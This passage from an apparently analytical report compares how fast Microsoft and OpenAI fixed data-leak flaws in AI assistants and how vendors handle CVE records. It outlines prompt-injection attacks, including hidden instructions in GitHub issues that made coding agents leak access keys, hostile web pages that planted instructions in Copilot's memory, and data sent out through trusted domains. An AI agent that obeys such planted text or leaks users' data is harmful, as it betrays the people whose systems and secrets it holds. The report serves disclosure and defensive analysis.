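| CoSnitch | Dec 2025 | | Aug 18, 2026 | Aug 18, 2026 | 230–260 | | Critical, CVSS 8.8 |
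| ShadowLeak | Jun 18, 2025 | | early Aug 2025 | Sep 18, 2025 | 44–53 | | |
| ChatGPT hidden channel | | | Feb 20, 2026 | Mar 30, 2026 | | | |
| Lockdown Mode bypass | | | Sep 18, 2026 | Nov 5, 2026 | | | |
| ChatGPT shared link | Oct 18, 2026 | by Oct 21, 2026 | Oct 26, 2026 | Oct 28, 2026 | 8 | $5,000 | P1 |

A blank cell marks a detail missing from the finders' reports, advisories and press coverage cited with these cases.

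The severity ratings come from different scales. P1 is OpenAI's most serious category. The EchoLeak score comes from Aim Security, as reported in SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*. Microsoft rated both SearchLeak and CoSnitch critical on its own scale, although their CVSS scores differ by more than two points. Both attacks work over a network, need no account, require a click and expose data. Microsoft scored CoSnitch higher because it also rated the possible damage to integrity and availability as high, whereas Microsoft's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026) counts only lost confidentiality for SearchLeak.

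Where only the month of the report or fix is known, the repair time is a range. EchoLeak took 90 days to fix if Aim reported it on January 31 and Microsoft fixed it on May 1, and 150 days if the dates were January 1 and May 31. The same calculation gives 230 to 260 days for CoSnitch. ShadowLeak took 44 to 53 days if "early August" means the first ten days of the month. The median of the five repair times is therefore between 90 and 135 days, and the median of the three Microsoft cases is between 135 and 150 days.

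The ChatGPT shared-link repair would have met a 30-day deadline, and the ShadowLeak repair a 60-day one. The three Microsoft repairs would all have missed both deadlines. One of them, EchoLeak, would have met a 90-day deadline only if it was reported late in one month and fixed early in another. Project Zero's planned cuts to 60 and then 30 days would make at most two more of these repairs late, and would also lengthen the time that a flaw was public but unfixed. If Varonis had published CoSnitch after 90 days, attackers could have read about it for 140 to 170 days before the fix, or for 200 to 230 days if it had published after 30. For Reprompt, attackers would have had 45 days with a 90-day deadline and 105 days with a 30-day one.

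Those figures hold only if Microsoft would have worked at the same pace against a deadline, which is doubtful. Varonis published CoSnitch on the day of the patch, and a vendor that expects the finder to wait has less reason to hurry. The table shows how long fixes took under the finders' actual arrangements with each vendor, and a fixed deadline might have made them faster.

Finders usually published within weeks of a fix. Parameter took two days, Radware about six weeks, and Check Point 38 days in one case and 48 in the other. In four of the five cases with a known repair time, the repair took at least two thirds of the time between the private report and publication, and in the fifth, ShadowLeak, it took about half. Rules about staying silent after a fix, such as Microsoft's 30-day rule, therefore usually affect the smaller part of the delay.

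### The eight-day repair in ChatGPT

ChatGPT's Preview feature can turn web-page code in a conversation into a small working page. The code may come from a stranger, so ChatGPT displays the page in a sandbox, a locked-down frame that cannot read the rest of the site. *A Shared ChatGPT Link Could Run Attacker Code in Your Session* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that Parameter's researchers got around the sandbox, without breaking it, by putting an interactive graph in the same conversation.

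ChatGPT loaded a maths library called MathLive into its main page to draw the graph. The library's on-screen keyboard accepted messages from any frame without checking the sender, and those messages could contain web-page code. The Preview could therefore send the attacker's code to the main page, where the browser treated it as part of ChatGPT's own site. This let the researchers act in the victim's signed-in session. In tests between separate accounts, they listed recent conversations, opened an unshared chat and sent a small part of it to their own server. The first version of the attack required the victim to open the link and click the Preview button once, but a later version required only opening the link.

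This attack used a web-security bug in a product that contains a language model, and OpenAI's engineers could reproduce the bug reliably. The attack did not depend on the model following a hostile instruction.

OpenAI received the report on October 18, 2026 through its bounty programme. Its staff reproduced the code execution and the theft of a private chat, and on October 21 raised the rating from P2 to P1. The company then changed two versions of ChatGPT's web interface, and by October 26 both rejected the messages the attack relied on. Infobae's *Un fallo de ChatGPT permitía acceder a conversaciones privadas* (2026) reports that the reward was $5,000 and that Simon Willison thought it might be low for a flaw with such reach.

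The last step of the attack used a script from YouTube, one of the outside sites ChatGPT's rules allowed scripts from. OpenAI could have blocked the demonstrated attack by removing YouTube from the allowed sites, but a Preview could still have pushed code into the main page. Rejecting the messages stopped the attack at an earlier step, so it also blocked variants with a different last step.

MathLive's developers changed the library on October 31, five days after OpenAI's fix and three days after publication. Its keyboard now accepts messages only from its own site unless a developer allows others. Other websites that used the old default may have been exposed during those three days, although an attacker would also have needed a way to place a malicious frame on them. The eight days in the table cover only OpenAI's repair of ChatGPT.

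### The eight-month repair in Copilot

Varonis found CoSnitch partly by asking Copilot about itself. According to Varonis' *CoSnitch* (2026), the researchers asked how a prompt could run without any action by the user. Copilot answered that this was impossible, and they kept asking why. In one of its refusals, Copilot mentioned an undocumented setting for Copilot links and described the protections that had disabled it. The researchers built a link with the setting, and it ran their prompt as soon as the page loaded.

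If Copilot's description was accurate, Microsoft had tried to close this route before and the block had failed or had never been complete. The test confirmed that the setting worked, but it didn't confirm this history, and a language model can generate a plausible but false history of its own software.

The automatic link was one of three vulnerabilities. Another let the attacker's prompt make Copilot search apps the victim had connected to it, such as Gmail, Google Drive or a calendar, and send out the results in a web address that Copilot fetched. In one test, Copilot retrieved an email that contained a password. The third was in Copilot's memory, the notes it keeps about a user between conversations. If a user asked for a summary of a hostile web page, Copilot could save instructions hidden in the page to its memory. They stayed there until the user found and deleted them, even if the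 user changed passwords and logged out.

Varonis says it told Microsoft about the flaw in December 2025 and that Microsoft shipped patches on August 18, 2026. There is no public breakdown of how long Microsoft spent reproducing the flaw and how long it spent designing, testing or waiting for a repair.

A page by the company Fame Systems reports an earlier partial fix, made quietly in February 2026. The page gives little detail and no stronger source confirms the fix, but *Microsoft patches a Copilot flaw that let one click steal your data* (Kantra, 2026) calls the August patch a "final fix", which would be consistent with an earlier one. A February fix would have come 32 to 89 days after the report, within a 90-day deadline. Counting it as the fix would lower the median of the five repair times from 90–135 days to 44–89 days.

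Whether Microsoft's repair should count as a fix depends on which part it changed. Disabling the automatic link would have removed the one-click attack and left users exposed mainly to hostile pages that they asked Copilot to summarise. A new filter on one kind of request might have done little. Fame Systems does not specify what changed, so it is unclear how long the full attack worked.

Other people may have found the same flaw during those months. Microsoft's advisory credits Lior Adar of Varonis, Spandan Pokhrel, and Anshuman Goel of Microsoft with finding it. They may have found it independently, or some of them may have worked together, and the advisory does not give the dates of their reports. Independent discovery would support Project Zero's and Anthropic's case for shorter deadlines. Even if the chance of rediscovery is only 0.1 percent a day, it is about 21 percent over 230 days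 and less than 1 percent over eight days.

### What could explain the gap

The published accounts do not explain why one repair took eight days and the other eight months, so any explanation is an inference from how the flaws worked and how long similar repairs took.

OpenAI's flaw was an ordinary web bug, and checking whether the page rejected messages from the wrong sender was a clear test of the fix. Part of CoSnitch was harder to repair because it relied on prompt injection through a web page. Microsoft may have needed months to limit what injected text could do to a user's memory without breaking the feature. But the automatic link was ordinary web-application behaviour that Microsoft could presumably have switched off much sooner.

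Reprompt is also evidence that conventional bugs, not just model behaviour, can be slow to fix. Copilot had a safeguard that removed sensitive data from web addresses before fetching them, but Varonis found that it applied only to the initial request, so an attacker could get the data out by telling Copilot to do everything twice. This was a conventional programming gap, but Microsoft took 135 days to fix the whole attack, which also relied on a prompt carried in a link.

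Severity ratings explain little of the difference in repair times, because the flaws with slow fixes also had high ratings. EchoLeak scored 9.3 and needed no click, yet took at least 90 days to fix. The speed of the assessment may matter more than the rating. OpenAI gave one report its top priority within three days, once its staff had reproduced the theft of a private chat. Adam Uzonyi's report of apparent medical records in ChatGPT received the same priority only after reviewers had closed it as not reproducible. A flaw that works on every attempt probably gets through triage sooner, whatever its eventual rating.

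The cases also required different numbers of repairs. Parameter's attack needed a chain of steps, and OpenAI could stop it by blocking one essential step. Varonis describes each CoSnitch vulnerability as a serious risk on its own, so Microsoft had to repair the link, the outgoing requests and the memory. If Microsoft waited to announce the fix until all three were done, the date in the table reflects the slowest repair.

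Microsoft may also have had other Copilot flaws to fix first. Reprompt was still unpatched when the CoSnitch report arrived. On May 7, 2026, Microsoft published two other records of information disclosure in Microsoft 365 Copilot. SearchLeak's record followed on June 4, and a record of tampering in Copilot (Microsoft, 2026) on June 18. The public records fit either a queue of separate repairs or a larger redesign that addressed several flaws together.

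The number of repairs is the explanation that best fits the technical accounts, but this sample cannot confirm it because the two fastest repairs were OpenAI's and the three slowest were Microsoft's. Any general difference between the companies in staffing, testing or release procedures could produce the same pattern. OpenAI has slow cases too. Embrace The Red's *Exfiltrating Your ChatGPT Chat History and Memories With Prompt Injection* describes a leak whose root cause an independent researcher had reported to OpenAI more than two years earlier. A useful comparison would need several dated repairs from the same company, some of web bugs and some of model behaviour.

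### Repeated findings in the same products

Varonis published CoSnitch after Reprompt and SearchLeak and calls it the third Copilot flaw it discovered in 2026. But the company reported CoSnitch in December 2025, before Microsoft fixed Reprompt in January. For a few weeks, Microsoft therefore had two open reports about links that submitted an attacker's prompt to Copilot Personal.

CoSnitch suggests that the Reprompt patch was narrow, but it is not evidence that researchers found a way around the finished patch. Seven months after patching Reprompt, Microsoft was still finishing its fix for another attack that began the same way. In Varonis' account of Reprompt, a prompt in a link ran immediately, but in its account of CoSnitch, the same kind of link only filled in the text box unless the attacker added the undocumented setting. This suggests that Microsoft had tightened something in between,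 perhaps by requiring the user to press Enter, a step the setting skipped. Neither company has published the date of any such change.

SearchLeak is a clearer case of one technique working again in another product. In January, Varonis wrote that Reprompt did not affect enterprise customers of Microsoft 365 Copilot. By June, it had found that a prompt in a link also worked in that product's search feature. Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026) says the researchers were surprised, because they had expected the enterprise version's extra safeguards to stop it. The January statement covered only Reprompt, so customers would have been wrong to take it as assurance about the technique in general. It is unclear whether the search feature was already vulnerable in January.

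The rest of the SearchLeak chain used older kinds of bug. Copilot converted dangerous page code into harmless text only after it had finished writing an answer, and by then the browser had already requested an image. The browser could load images only from approved addresses, but Bing was one of them, and Bing's servers would fetch an outside address on the attacker's behalf. Varonis notes that the attack needed every one of these steps, so Microsoft could have stopped it by fixing any of them. Microsoft's record does not specify which it fixed. If it closed the route through Bing but did nothing about prompts in links, the next researcher would only need to find another way to send data out.

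Lists of approved addresses fail in several of these products because strangers can use a trusted site for their own purposes. In November 2025, the security company Tenable reported that attackers could disguise harmful links in ChatGPT as Bing links, according to The Hacker News' *Researchers Find ChatGPT Vulnerabilities That Let Attackers Trick AI Into Leaking Data* (2025). Embrace The Red found that ChatGPT trusted a Microsoft domain where anyone can rent storage and read its access records. A vendor can remove one such address from its list in minutes, but the weakness remains until the vendor checks what outsiders can do on every remaining address.

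*ChatGPT falls to new data-pilfering attack* reports that OpenAI introduced measures that blocked ShadowLeak, but Radware got around them with modest effort, using a modified version of the attack that it named ZombieAgent. The August 2025 date in the table is correct for the attack Radware first demonstrated, but Deep Research could still leak mail after that date.

Two teams found different flaws in ChatGPT's Preview feature within weeks of each other. Check Point bypassed Lockdown Mode with a pop-up window that opened outside the sandbox, where the mode's restrictions no longer applied. OpenAI removed the two sandbox permissions responsible on September 18, and the researchers retested their technique and confirmed that it no longer worked, according to Clubic's *Même avec son mode de verrouillage activé, ChatGPT laissait fuiter des conversations*. Thirty days later, Parameter reported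 its shared-link flaw. Check Point told The Hacker News that the two were separate vulnerabilities in the same component (*Researchers Bypass ChatGPT Lockdown Mode to Exfiltrate Chats Without User Interaction*, 2026). The September retest was sound, but it covered only Check Point's technique and could not have revealed the other flaw.

These cases do not show how often fixes fail. Researchers tend to return to a product where they have already found something, because they know how it works and have their tests ready, so Varonis' three findings partly reflect where it was looking. Its researchers also found RovoBlast, in which one click made Atlassian's assistant Rovo leak data. They credit Tenable with earlier work on prompts in links for ChatGPT, and LayerX with earlier work on the same technique for the AI search engine Perplexity. Many assistants let links submit a prompt for convenience,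 so the repetition stems at least partly from shared design.

### Who is missing from the sample

The median is too low because this table includes only published flaws, and most finders publish after the repair, which hides the slowest cases. On August 17, 2026, Microsoft had known about CoSnitch for at least 229 days, but the public had no reason to include it in any calculation. Other reports just as old may still be waiting for a fix, and vendors may have closed others without one.

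Published cases may also leave out many quick repairs, which would make the typical repair look slower than it is. Vendors may fix many minor flaws within days, and the people who found them may see no reason to write about them or may be barred from doing so by a bounty's confidentiality terms. Without a count of these cases, nobody can tell whether the typical repair is faster or slower than the published ones.

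Some published cases have no single repair date. When Tenable's November 2025 report described seven weaknesses in ChatGPT, OpenAI had addressed only some of them. The three Claude flaws known together as Claudy Day became public with two fixes still pending. Leaving such cases out removes unfinished repairs from the average, but using the date of the first fix would make the vendor look faster than it was. Published flaws in Gemini's handling of calendar entries and notifications also have no usable repair time, so the five figures cover only Microsoft and OpenAI.

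Most of the finders are companies that sell security products, and Varonis ends its CoSnitch article by offering a product demonstration. These companies have a reason to choose dramatic flaws, name them and emphasise how hard they are to detect. They have less reason to misstate a date, which the vendor could easily contradict. Still, the dates when flaws were reported to vendors come from the finders or from journalists. The two Microsoft records confirm that the SearchLeak and CoSnitch flaws were real and show when the company announced them, but not when it first heard of them.

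Lutra Security's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026) shows that Microsoft reserved SearchLeak's CVE number on April 30, 2026, 35 days before it published the record. This interval does not show how long the repair took, or even give a reliable minimum, because a vendor can reserve a number well after it receives a report, or before it knows which flaw will use it.

Whisper Leak avoids some of this bias because it starts with a list of 28 model providers and counts all of them, including those that declined to act or never answered. The four providers it names as having deployed defences took about one to five months.

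## Whether customers are told: CVE records, advisories and silent fixes

Microsoft has published CVE records for some server-side fixes since 2024, whereas OpenAI's policy is generally not to. A notice matters more to people who run a tool in their own systems, because they have to update the tool themselves. Yet in April 2026 a researcher described making coding agents from Anthropic, Google and GitHub leak credentials, and none of the three companies had issued a CVE record or an advisory.

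### How a flaw gets a CVE record

The CVE program had 502 CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) at the end of March 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA*. They include vendors, research teams, bug bounty companies and national response centres. Each CNA works within a published scope, and an organisation called a root supervises each group of CNAs.

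The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), which took effect on August 25, set the current procedure. The CNA whose scope fits the product best, usually the vendor, gets the first chance to assign a CVE number. It decides whether a report describes a vulnerability and can reserve a number while engineers work on the fix. Once the flaw and its number are public, the CNA should publish the CVE record within 24 hours and must do so within 72. The record must name at least one affected product, give the type or cause of the flaw, and link to a public source other than the record itself.

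Once a flaw is public, the root can overrule a vendor that refuses to assign a CVE number. If the vendor declines, has announced in advance that it will not assign a number, or does not answer within 72 hours, the root must decide whether a vulnerability exists. If one exists, the root directs another CNA to assign the number. The finder has less leverage before publication, because a vendor that denies the vulnerability can force the finder into a dispute procedure.

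The August version also added a rule that a CNA must offer a way to request a CVE number without terms restricting publication of the record. A CNA that doesn't gives up its right to be first to assign the number. A vendor that took requests only through a bounty with a confidentiality clause could therefore lose that right.

### Why the catalogue left out hosted services

CVE records suit software that administrators can check and update themselves, but only the operator can repair an online service. The CVE Program's *CVE Counting Rules*, an older guide for the organizations that assign CVE IDs (CNAs), therefore had them check whether a flaw was in software that customers could install or control, or only in an online service.

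Members of the programme's board argued over the exclusion in a February 2017 mailing-list thread, *CVE for hosted services* (CVE Program, 2017). One participant discussed a recent leak at Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many other companies' websites. He wrote that a record could easily name the service and the kind of data, but asked whether it should also list the businesses that used Cloudflare. AI vendors face the same difficulty, because one hosted model may run inside hundreds of other companies' products.

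In 2019 the programme began allowing CNAs to assign CVE numbers to cloud vulnerabilities if customers or other companies had to do something to resolve them. According to Microsoft's *Anatomy of a Cloud-Service Security Update* (2022), the company applied this rule by issuing a record when it wanted customers or the industry to act, and otherwise notifying only the customers it believed were affected.

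The rules changed again in 2024 and now recommend, but do not require, that CNAs disclose a vulnerability and assign it a CVE number if it could cause significant harm, or if anyone outside the vendor has to act or assess a risk. CNAs may not base the decision solely on the type of technology, and the rule names cloud services and artificial intelligence as examples. A notice to CNAs on The Mail Archive encouraged them to lean towards assigning numbers but left each one to decide what counts as significant harm.

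"Risk assessment" could cover nearly every serious leak from a workplace assistant. An employer whose confidential mail may have left the company has a risk to assess, even if the vendor fixed the flaw months ago. If customers can't assess much without information that only the vendor holds, as a vendor might object, that is also a reason for the vendor to publish it.

### Current practice at four vendors

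Microsoft announced in June 2024 that it would issue CVE records for critical vulnerabilities in its cloud services whether or not customers had to do anything. Microsoft's *Toward greater transparency* (2024) explains that the industry had stayed silent because cloud providers assumed that customers with no update to install needed no further information. The new records cover flaws found by Microsoft's own staff as well as those reported by outsiders. The Stack's *Microsoft pushes patches for a trio of critical Azure vulnerabilities* describes three such flaws from 2025, all found through internal testing.

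These records are brief. BeyondMachines' *Microsoft patches critical flaws in core Cloud Services* quotes Microsoft's standard wording, which says that the company has already dealt with the problem and that "the purpose of this CVE is to provide further transparency." The EchoLeak record, reproduced in GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), describes the flaw in one sentence. It has a dash in place of the affected version and does not state when the flaw appeared or when Microsoft fixed it. Microsoft scored EchoLeak's severity at 9.3, higher than the US National Vulnerability Database's (NVD) 7.5, because Microsoft counted some damage to integrity and effects beyond the vulnerable component.

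GCVE's *CVE-2026-24299* (2026) shows that Microsoft published a record in March 2026 for another leak in the same product, with a score of only 5.3. The low score does not prove that Microsoft records more than the critical flaws it promised to, because the company rated SearchLeak critical on its own scale despite a CVSS score of 6.5. All three records are titled "M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability", so a customer who has read about a named attack would need the CVE number to find the right one.

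Google Cloud followed with a similar rule for critical flaws in November 2024, as Kovacs reported in *Google Cloud to Assign CVEs to Critical Vulnerabilities*. It also publishes some less severe flaws. One Google Cloud notice, rated High, covers a flaw in a service that connects business applications and gives the patch date as December 11, 2025. vuln.today lists a critical flaw in a hosted AI shopping-search service that let one customer reach another's stored data, and says it affects versions before April 27, 2026. Both entries use a date in place of a version number, so customers know when their exposure ended. The 2024 announcement concerned Google Cloud's products, so it is unclear whether Google applies the same rule to the consumer Gemini app.

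OpenAI (2025) takes the opposite position in a policy dated November 20, 2025. The company is a CNA and generally assigns CVE IDs to vulnerabilities in software it distributes, but it will "generally not reserve a CVE ID for server-side issues". It also excludes jailbreaks, misconfigurations and flaws found in its normal internal security work. The policy does cover, for example, a flaw in Atlas, OpenAI's web browser, which users install. NVD's *CVE-2026-11326 Detail* lists the affected versions and includes advice to upgrade.

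OpenAI's exclusion is hard to reconcile with the rule against deciding by type of technology, which was already in force when the company wrote its policy. The word "generally" leaves room for exceptions, and OpenAI could argue that its test is whether users have to act. Either way, because OpenAI has said in advance that it won't assign a number, a finder who has published a ChatGPT flaw can ask the root for one. Hosted OpenAI products have had CVE records before. CVELogic's *openai CVE Vulnerabilities & CVE List* includes one for ChatGPT and one for Operator, a browsing agent. Both have 2025 numbers, and the Operator record was published four months before the policy.

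Anthropic became a CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) on July 28, 2026, according to *Anthropic's CNA Designation Marks the Industrialization of Vulnerability Discovery* (Callahan, 2026). Its scope covers software, services and open-source projects that it develops, maintains or distributes. Because the scope includes services, Anthropic can assign CVE IDs to flaws in hosted Claude, but the scope does not commit it to doing so. Other CNAs had already been assigning IDs to flaws in Anthropic's products for a year. Akaoma's *anthropic CVE Vulnerabilities & Metrics* counted 27 records by May 12, 2026, including some for flaws in the coding assistant Claude Code. The earliest record was from August 2025.

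### Comment and Control

Aonan Guan, a security engineer, found the flaws disclosed in April, with help from Zhengyu Liu and Gavin Zhong of Johns Hopkins University. The attack, which he named Comment and Control, worked on three agents that programmers connect to GitHub, a site for storing and discussing code: Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review, Google's Gemini CLI Action and GitHub's own Copilot Agent.

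All three can run on GitHub Actions, which starts automated jobs when something happens in a project. The agent reads what strangers write when they propose a code change or report a problem, and the same job often holds passwords and access keys that the agent needs. Guan put instructions in the text, the agents followed them, and the keys leaked through GitHub itself, for example in a public comment. The job started automatically with the Anthropic and Google tools, but with Copilot a developer first had to assign the stranger's report to the agent. The instructions in that report were invisible on the normal page.

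Guan reported the Anthropic flaw through HackerOne in October 2025, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties, then kept quiet*. Anthropic asked whether the attack could also steal GitHub credentials. After confirming that it could, the company raised the severity score from 9.3 to 9.4 in November and paid $100. It expanded the security advice in the tool's documentation but published no advisory. GitHub first called the problem a known issue that it could not reproduce, then paid $500 in March.

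SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection* reports that Google paid $1,337. GitHub told Guan that his work had "sparked some great internal discussions", but classified the problem as a known architectural limitation. Google added instructions telling the model to be more careful but did not change the agent's tools. Anthropic blocked one command the attack had used. Guan said the method still worked in principle, though he had not attempted a full bypass of the fix.

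Anthropic confirmed a critical flaw and changed its tool about five months before users could read about it. Users who had pinned their projects to an older version would have kept the old behaviour, and Guan complains that they had no way of knowing. A vulnerability scanner needs a CVE record to match against, and a security team has nothing to follow up if no advisory is published.

Under the CVE rules, a CNA should assign a CVE ID whether or not a fix exists. The vendors therefore couldn't use those rules to justify withholding a record by arguing that a record implies a fixable defect and that no release of these agents was safe from prompt injection. A notice could also have recommended a measure that works on any version, such as keeping keys out of jobs that read text from outsiders.

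### What the Black Hat findings added

Four months later, the security company Novee presented attacks on Claude Code, Gemini CLI and OpenAI's Codex at the Black Hat conference in Las Vegas. Underhill (2026) reports in *Critical Flaws Found in Anthropic, Google, and OpenAI Coding Agents* that a single malicious problem report on GitHub could start each attack. The attacks targeted the vendors' own code repositories, which ran the agents in their default configurations.

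The attack on Claude Code let the researchers run commands, read files and steal GitHub and Anthropic credentials. Anthropic released several patches while the two sides were still in contact and eventually assigned CVE-2026-54316. The researchers also got past limits on which commands Gemini CLI could run, which could have let an attacker tamper with software that other people download. Google gave the flaw the maximum score of 10.0 and changed which material the tool trusts when no one is present to approve its actions. Underhill doesn't give a CVE number for it. With Codex, an attacker's instructions could persist in a file that later stages of the same job read. OpenAI separated the stages in its own repository and documented the file as untrusted input, but the researchers warned that other organisations with similar set-ups might still be vulnerable.

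Novee traced the flaws to the software that manages the model's permissions, tools and memory. They are easier to describe in a CVE record because an engineer can identify a command the program should have refused and the version that refuses it. GitHub's phrase "architectural limitation" is less convincing for a flaw of this kind.

The findings also weaken the case for relying on documentation. According to Vulners, the CNA that issued CVE-2026-35022 for another reported problem in Claude Code withdrew it because the program's help text warned users to run the non-interactive mode only in directories they trust. The current rules allow a CNA to decide that a well-documented and widely known default is not a vulnerability. But Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all had exploitable default configurations in their own repositories. If their own engineers missed the danger, a warning in the help text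 is unlikely to protect a small project that copied its set-up from an example.

### Severity and policy as explanations

| Flaw | Where the assistant runs | CVSS score | Public record |
|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak, Microsoft 365 Copilot | Vendor's servers | 9.3 | CVE-2025-32711 |
| Microsoft 365 Copilot leak, March 2026 | Vendor's servers | 5.3 | CVE-2026-24299 |
| Google's AI shopping search | Vendor's servers | 9.3 | Yes |
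| ChatGPT image display, 2025 | Vendor's servers | | CVE-2025-43714 |
| OpenAI Atlas browser | User's machine | | CVE-2026-11326 |
| Claude Code Security Review | Automated GitHub job | 9.4 | None by April 2026 |
| Gemini CLI Action | Automated GitHub job | | None by April 2026 |
| GitHub Copilot Agent | Automated GitHub job | | None by April 2026 |
| Claude Code, Black Hat | Automated GitHub job | | CVE-2026-54316 |
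| Gemini CLI, Black Hat | Automated GitHub job | 10.0 | No number reported |
| Codex, Black Hat | Automated GitHub job | | No number reported |

*A blank score means that the accounts cited here do not give one.*

Severity does not explain which flaws get CVE records. Microsoft published one for a flaw with a severity score of 5.3, but Anthropic published none for a flaw that scored 9.4.

Vendor policy is a better explanation for hosted products. Microsoft and Google Cloud have promised to publish CVE records for critical flaws and do so, while OpenAI has said that it generally won't publish them. The four ChatGPT flaws with published timelines have no public CVSS score, which is consistent with OpenAI not creating records for them. This is weak evidence, though, because accounts of Microsoft's Reprompt flaw don't give a score either.

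Policy explains much less about which flaws get CVE records when the tools run in customers' own projects. Flaws in Claude Code had CVE records before and after Comment and Control, yet Guan's finding in the closely related review tool had none. At GitHub, which Microsoft owns, a prompt-injection flaw in Copilot received CVE-2025-53773 in August 2025, according to Willison's *The Summer of Johann*. Eight months later, a prompt-injection flaw in Copilot Agent had no CVE number.

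Whether a problem gets a CVE number may depend on whether the vendor regards it as a defect in its program or as a known risk of using a language model. In the Copilot case that got one, the attacker tricked the assistant into editing a configuration file, and a program can be made to refuse such edits. GitHub called the later Copilot problem a limitation, and Anthropic and OpenAI each responded to a finding by changing their documentation. This explanation fits better than severity does, but there are few cases, and Anthropic and Google both changed their tools after Guan's reports without publishing a CVE record.

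The CVE rules allow this distinction, since a CNA should not normally treat a way around an inherently imperfect detection method as a vulnerability. If a researcher persuades Gemini to ignore its new instructions, Google could call that a bypass of an imperfect safeguard. As with bounty reports, a request for a CVE number is harder to refuse if it describes the stolen key.

### The argument over silent fixes

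Security Point Break (2026) points out that customers can still check their logs and review their configurations after a cloud fix. Vendors that fix flaws silently can argue that customers have nothing to do, but in the case of EchoLeak this was true only of the repair, and customers still had reason to investigate the months before it. An employer that learned of EchoLeak could work out which mailboxes Copilot had been able to read, look for suspicious external mail and restrict the assistant's access. For this it needs dates, which Microsoft's record lacks. It also needs reliable logs, and Microsoft declined to announce a separate flaw that affected Copilot's logging.

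In the Claude Code Security Review case, customers could update the tool, reduce its permissions and replace any key it might have leaked. Replacing a key takes little time and protects the project even if nobody can tell whether someone stole it. Customers could also look for evidence of an attack themselves, because the attack left its output in a comment or log in the project's GitHub account.

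Microsoft's older practice of writing only to affected customers partly works for hosted services. Such a notice can be more specific than a public record, and unaffected customers don't have to deal with it. But the vendor can notify the right people only if it has searched for victims and its logs can identify them. For a tool that anyone can download, the vendor may not even have a list of users.

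Vendors also worry that a notice will help attackers. In 2022 Microsoft gave this as a reason to control information until customers had time to act. That reasoning suits installed software, but when a vendor silently changes a coding tool, attackers can still compare the versions while ordinary users aren't told. With EchoLeak, every customer had the fix before Microsoft published its one-sentence record, which contained almost nothing an attacker could reuse. Detailed write-ups carry more risk, but a vendor can leave out the technique and still name the product, the dates and the kind of data at risk.

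Keeping a fixed flaw secret can also leave other companies' users exposed. Google's researchers found and fixed vulnerabilities in its AI platform Vertex AI, then found similar ones at another large cloud provider and reported them. Venables (2024) concludes in *AI vendors should share vulnerability research* that not disclosing fixed flaws makes the same flaws more likely to remain elsewhere. Guan told all three vendors in his study about the flaws he found, but makers of similar agents had to wait for his article to learn about them.

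The volume of CVE records is a bigger problem than it was in 2024. June 2026 had more than 3.5 times as many high- and critical-severity records as any month before April 2026, according to Epoch AI. NIST, the US standards institute that runs the NVD, now adds detail only to the highest-risk records, according to Help Net Security's *NIST admits defeat on NVD backlog, will enrich only highest-risk CVEs* (2026). It has also set aside its backlog from before March 2026, The Record reports. Adding a record for every minor chatbot fix would make the catalogue harder to use.

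Microsoft already addresses the volume of records for hosted services by labelling them "exclusively-hosted-service", so that customers can filter them out. Under the CVE rules, this label means only that the product exists solely as a hosted service, but Microsoft and Google Cloud use it to tell customers that they don't need to act. An administrator who hides these records to save time will also hide EchoLeak, which may have exposed the company's mail. A separate label for flaws that could have leaked customer data would solve this without adding any records. The volume argument is even weaker for installed tools, because a scanner alerts only the people who have the affected version.

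Regulators and researchers also need public records. Legal reporting duties often depend on whether someone exploited a flaw, but a dated public entry still helps a regulator check a vendor's account. Researchers need to know which weaknesses recur and how long repairs take. The security company Wiz has tried to make up for missing records on cloud services with its own database, which held nearly 200 issues in November 2024, but an outside database can list only issues that someone has made public.

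Uneven reporting also distorts comparisons between vendors. As of late August 2026, Radical Notion's *Anthropic Vulnerabilities* listed 39 CVE records for Anthropic, while CVELogic listed two for OpenAI. These counts are a poor measure of safety because they include only flaws that became public, and OpenAI's policy keeps most server-side flaws out of the CVE catalogue.

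## What "no evidence of exploitation" means

Vendors, finders or journalists have said that attackers did not exploit six published data-leak flaws in Copilot and ChatGPT, or that nobody has seen evidence that they did. None of these statements explains what anyone checked. Public vulnerability records have fields for exploitation, but the entries depend mostly on public reports, which often start with the vendor's own notice. A search of the vendor's logs would provide much better evidence, though its value would depend on how likely the search was to find an attack.

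### What vendors and finders said

Microsoft made its firmest claims about EchoLeak. A spokesperson thanked Aim Security for reporting the flaw "so it could be addressed before our customers were impacted" (Goldman, 2025, *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked*). According to SC Media, Microsoft also said in its disclosure that nobody had exploited the flaw against real victims. The Next Web writes that Microsoft fixed SearchLeak before anyone exploited it, and that the company says there is no evidence of malicious use. The first of these SearchLeak claims is broader than the second, because it covers every account the flaw could have exposed rather than only what Microsoft has seen.

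Finders tend to say that they have seen no evidence of exploitation, which is a weaker claim than saying that none occurred. Varonis wrote of CoSnitch that the company "has seen no evidence that the attack has been exploited in the wild". Radware's researchers said much the same about ShadowLeak, according to Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Fixed ChatGPT Security Flaw That Put Gmail Data at Risk* (2025). A finder normally can't read the vendor's logs, so it would learn of an attack only if one reached its own customers or someone told it. Varonis writes that CoSnitch's outgoing request looked like any other request Copilot makes to fetch a page, and that the change to Copilot's memory left no log entry that security tools would flag. If so, Varonis would probably have seen no evidence even if someone had used the attack.

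Others often strengthen the wording when they repeat it. TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions* reports that CoSnitch "doesn't seem to have been exploited in the wild", because Varonis "could not find any evidence of abuse". Varonis had said only that it had seen none, which does not imply that it looked. A United Nations University page attributes the no-evidence statement to Microsoft as well. Varonis's article on Reprompt makes no claim about past attacks and says only that the patch helps prevent future ones, but BeyondMachines writes that "No exploitation of the Reprompt method has been detected in the wild", without naming anyone who tried to detect it. TechRadar also writes that Check Point found the hidden channel in ChatGPT before anyone exploited it, but gives no grounds.

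Statements like these could rest on a search of past logs that found nothing, on a lack of complaints, or on no check at all. The published wording doesn't show which applies to any of the six flaws. Microsoft and OpenAI may well have searched, since they hold the logs and a company has some reason to check before telling a reporter that its customers were unaffected.

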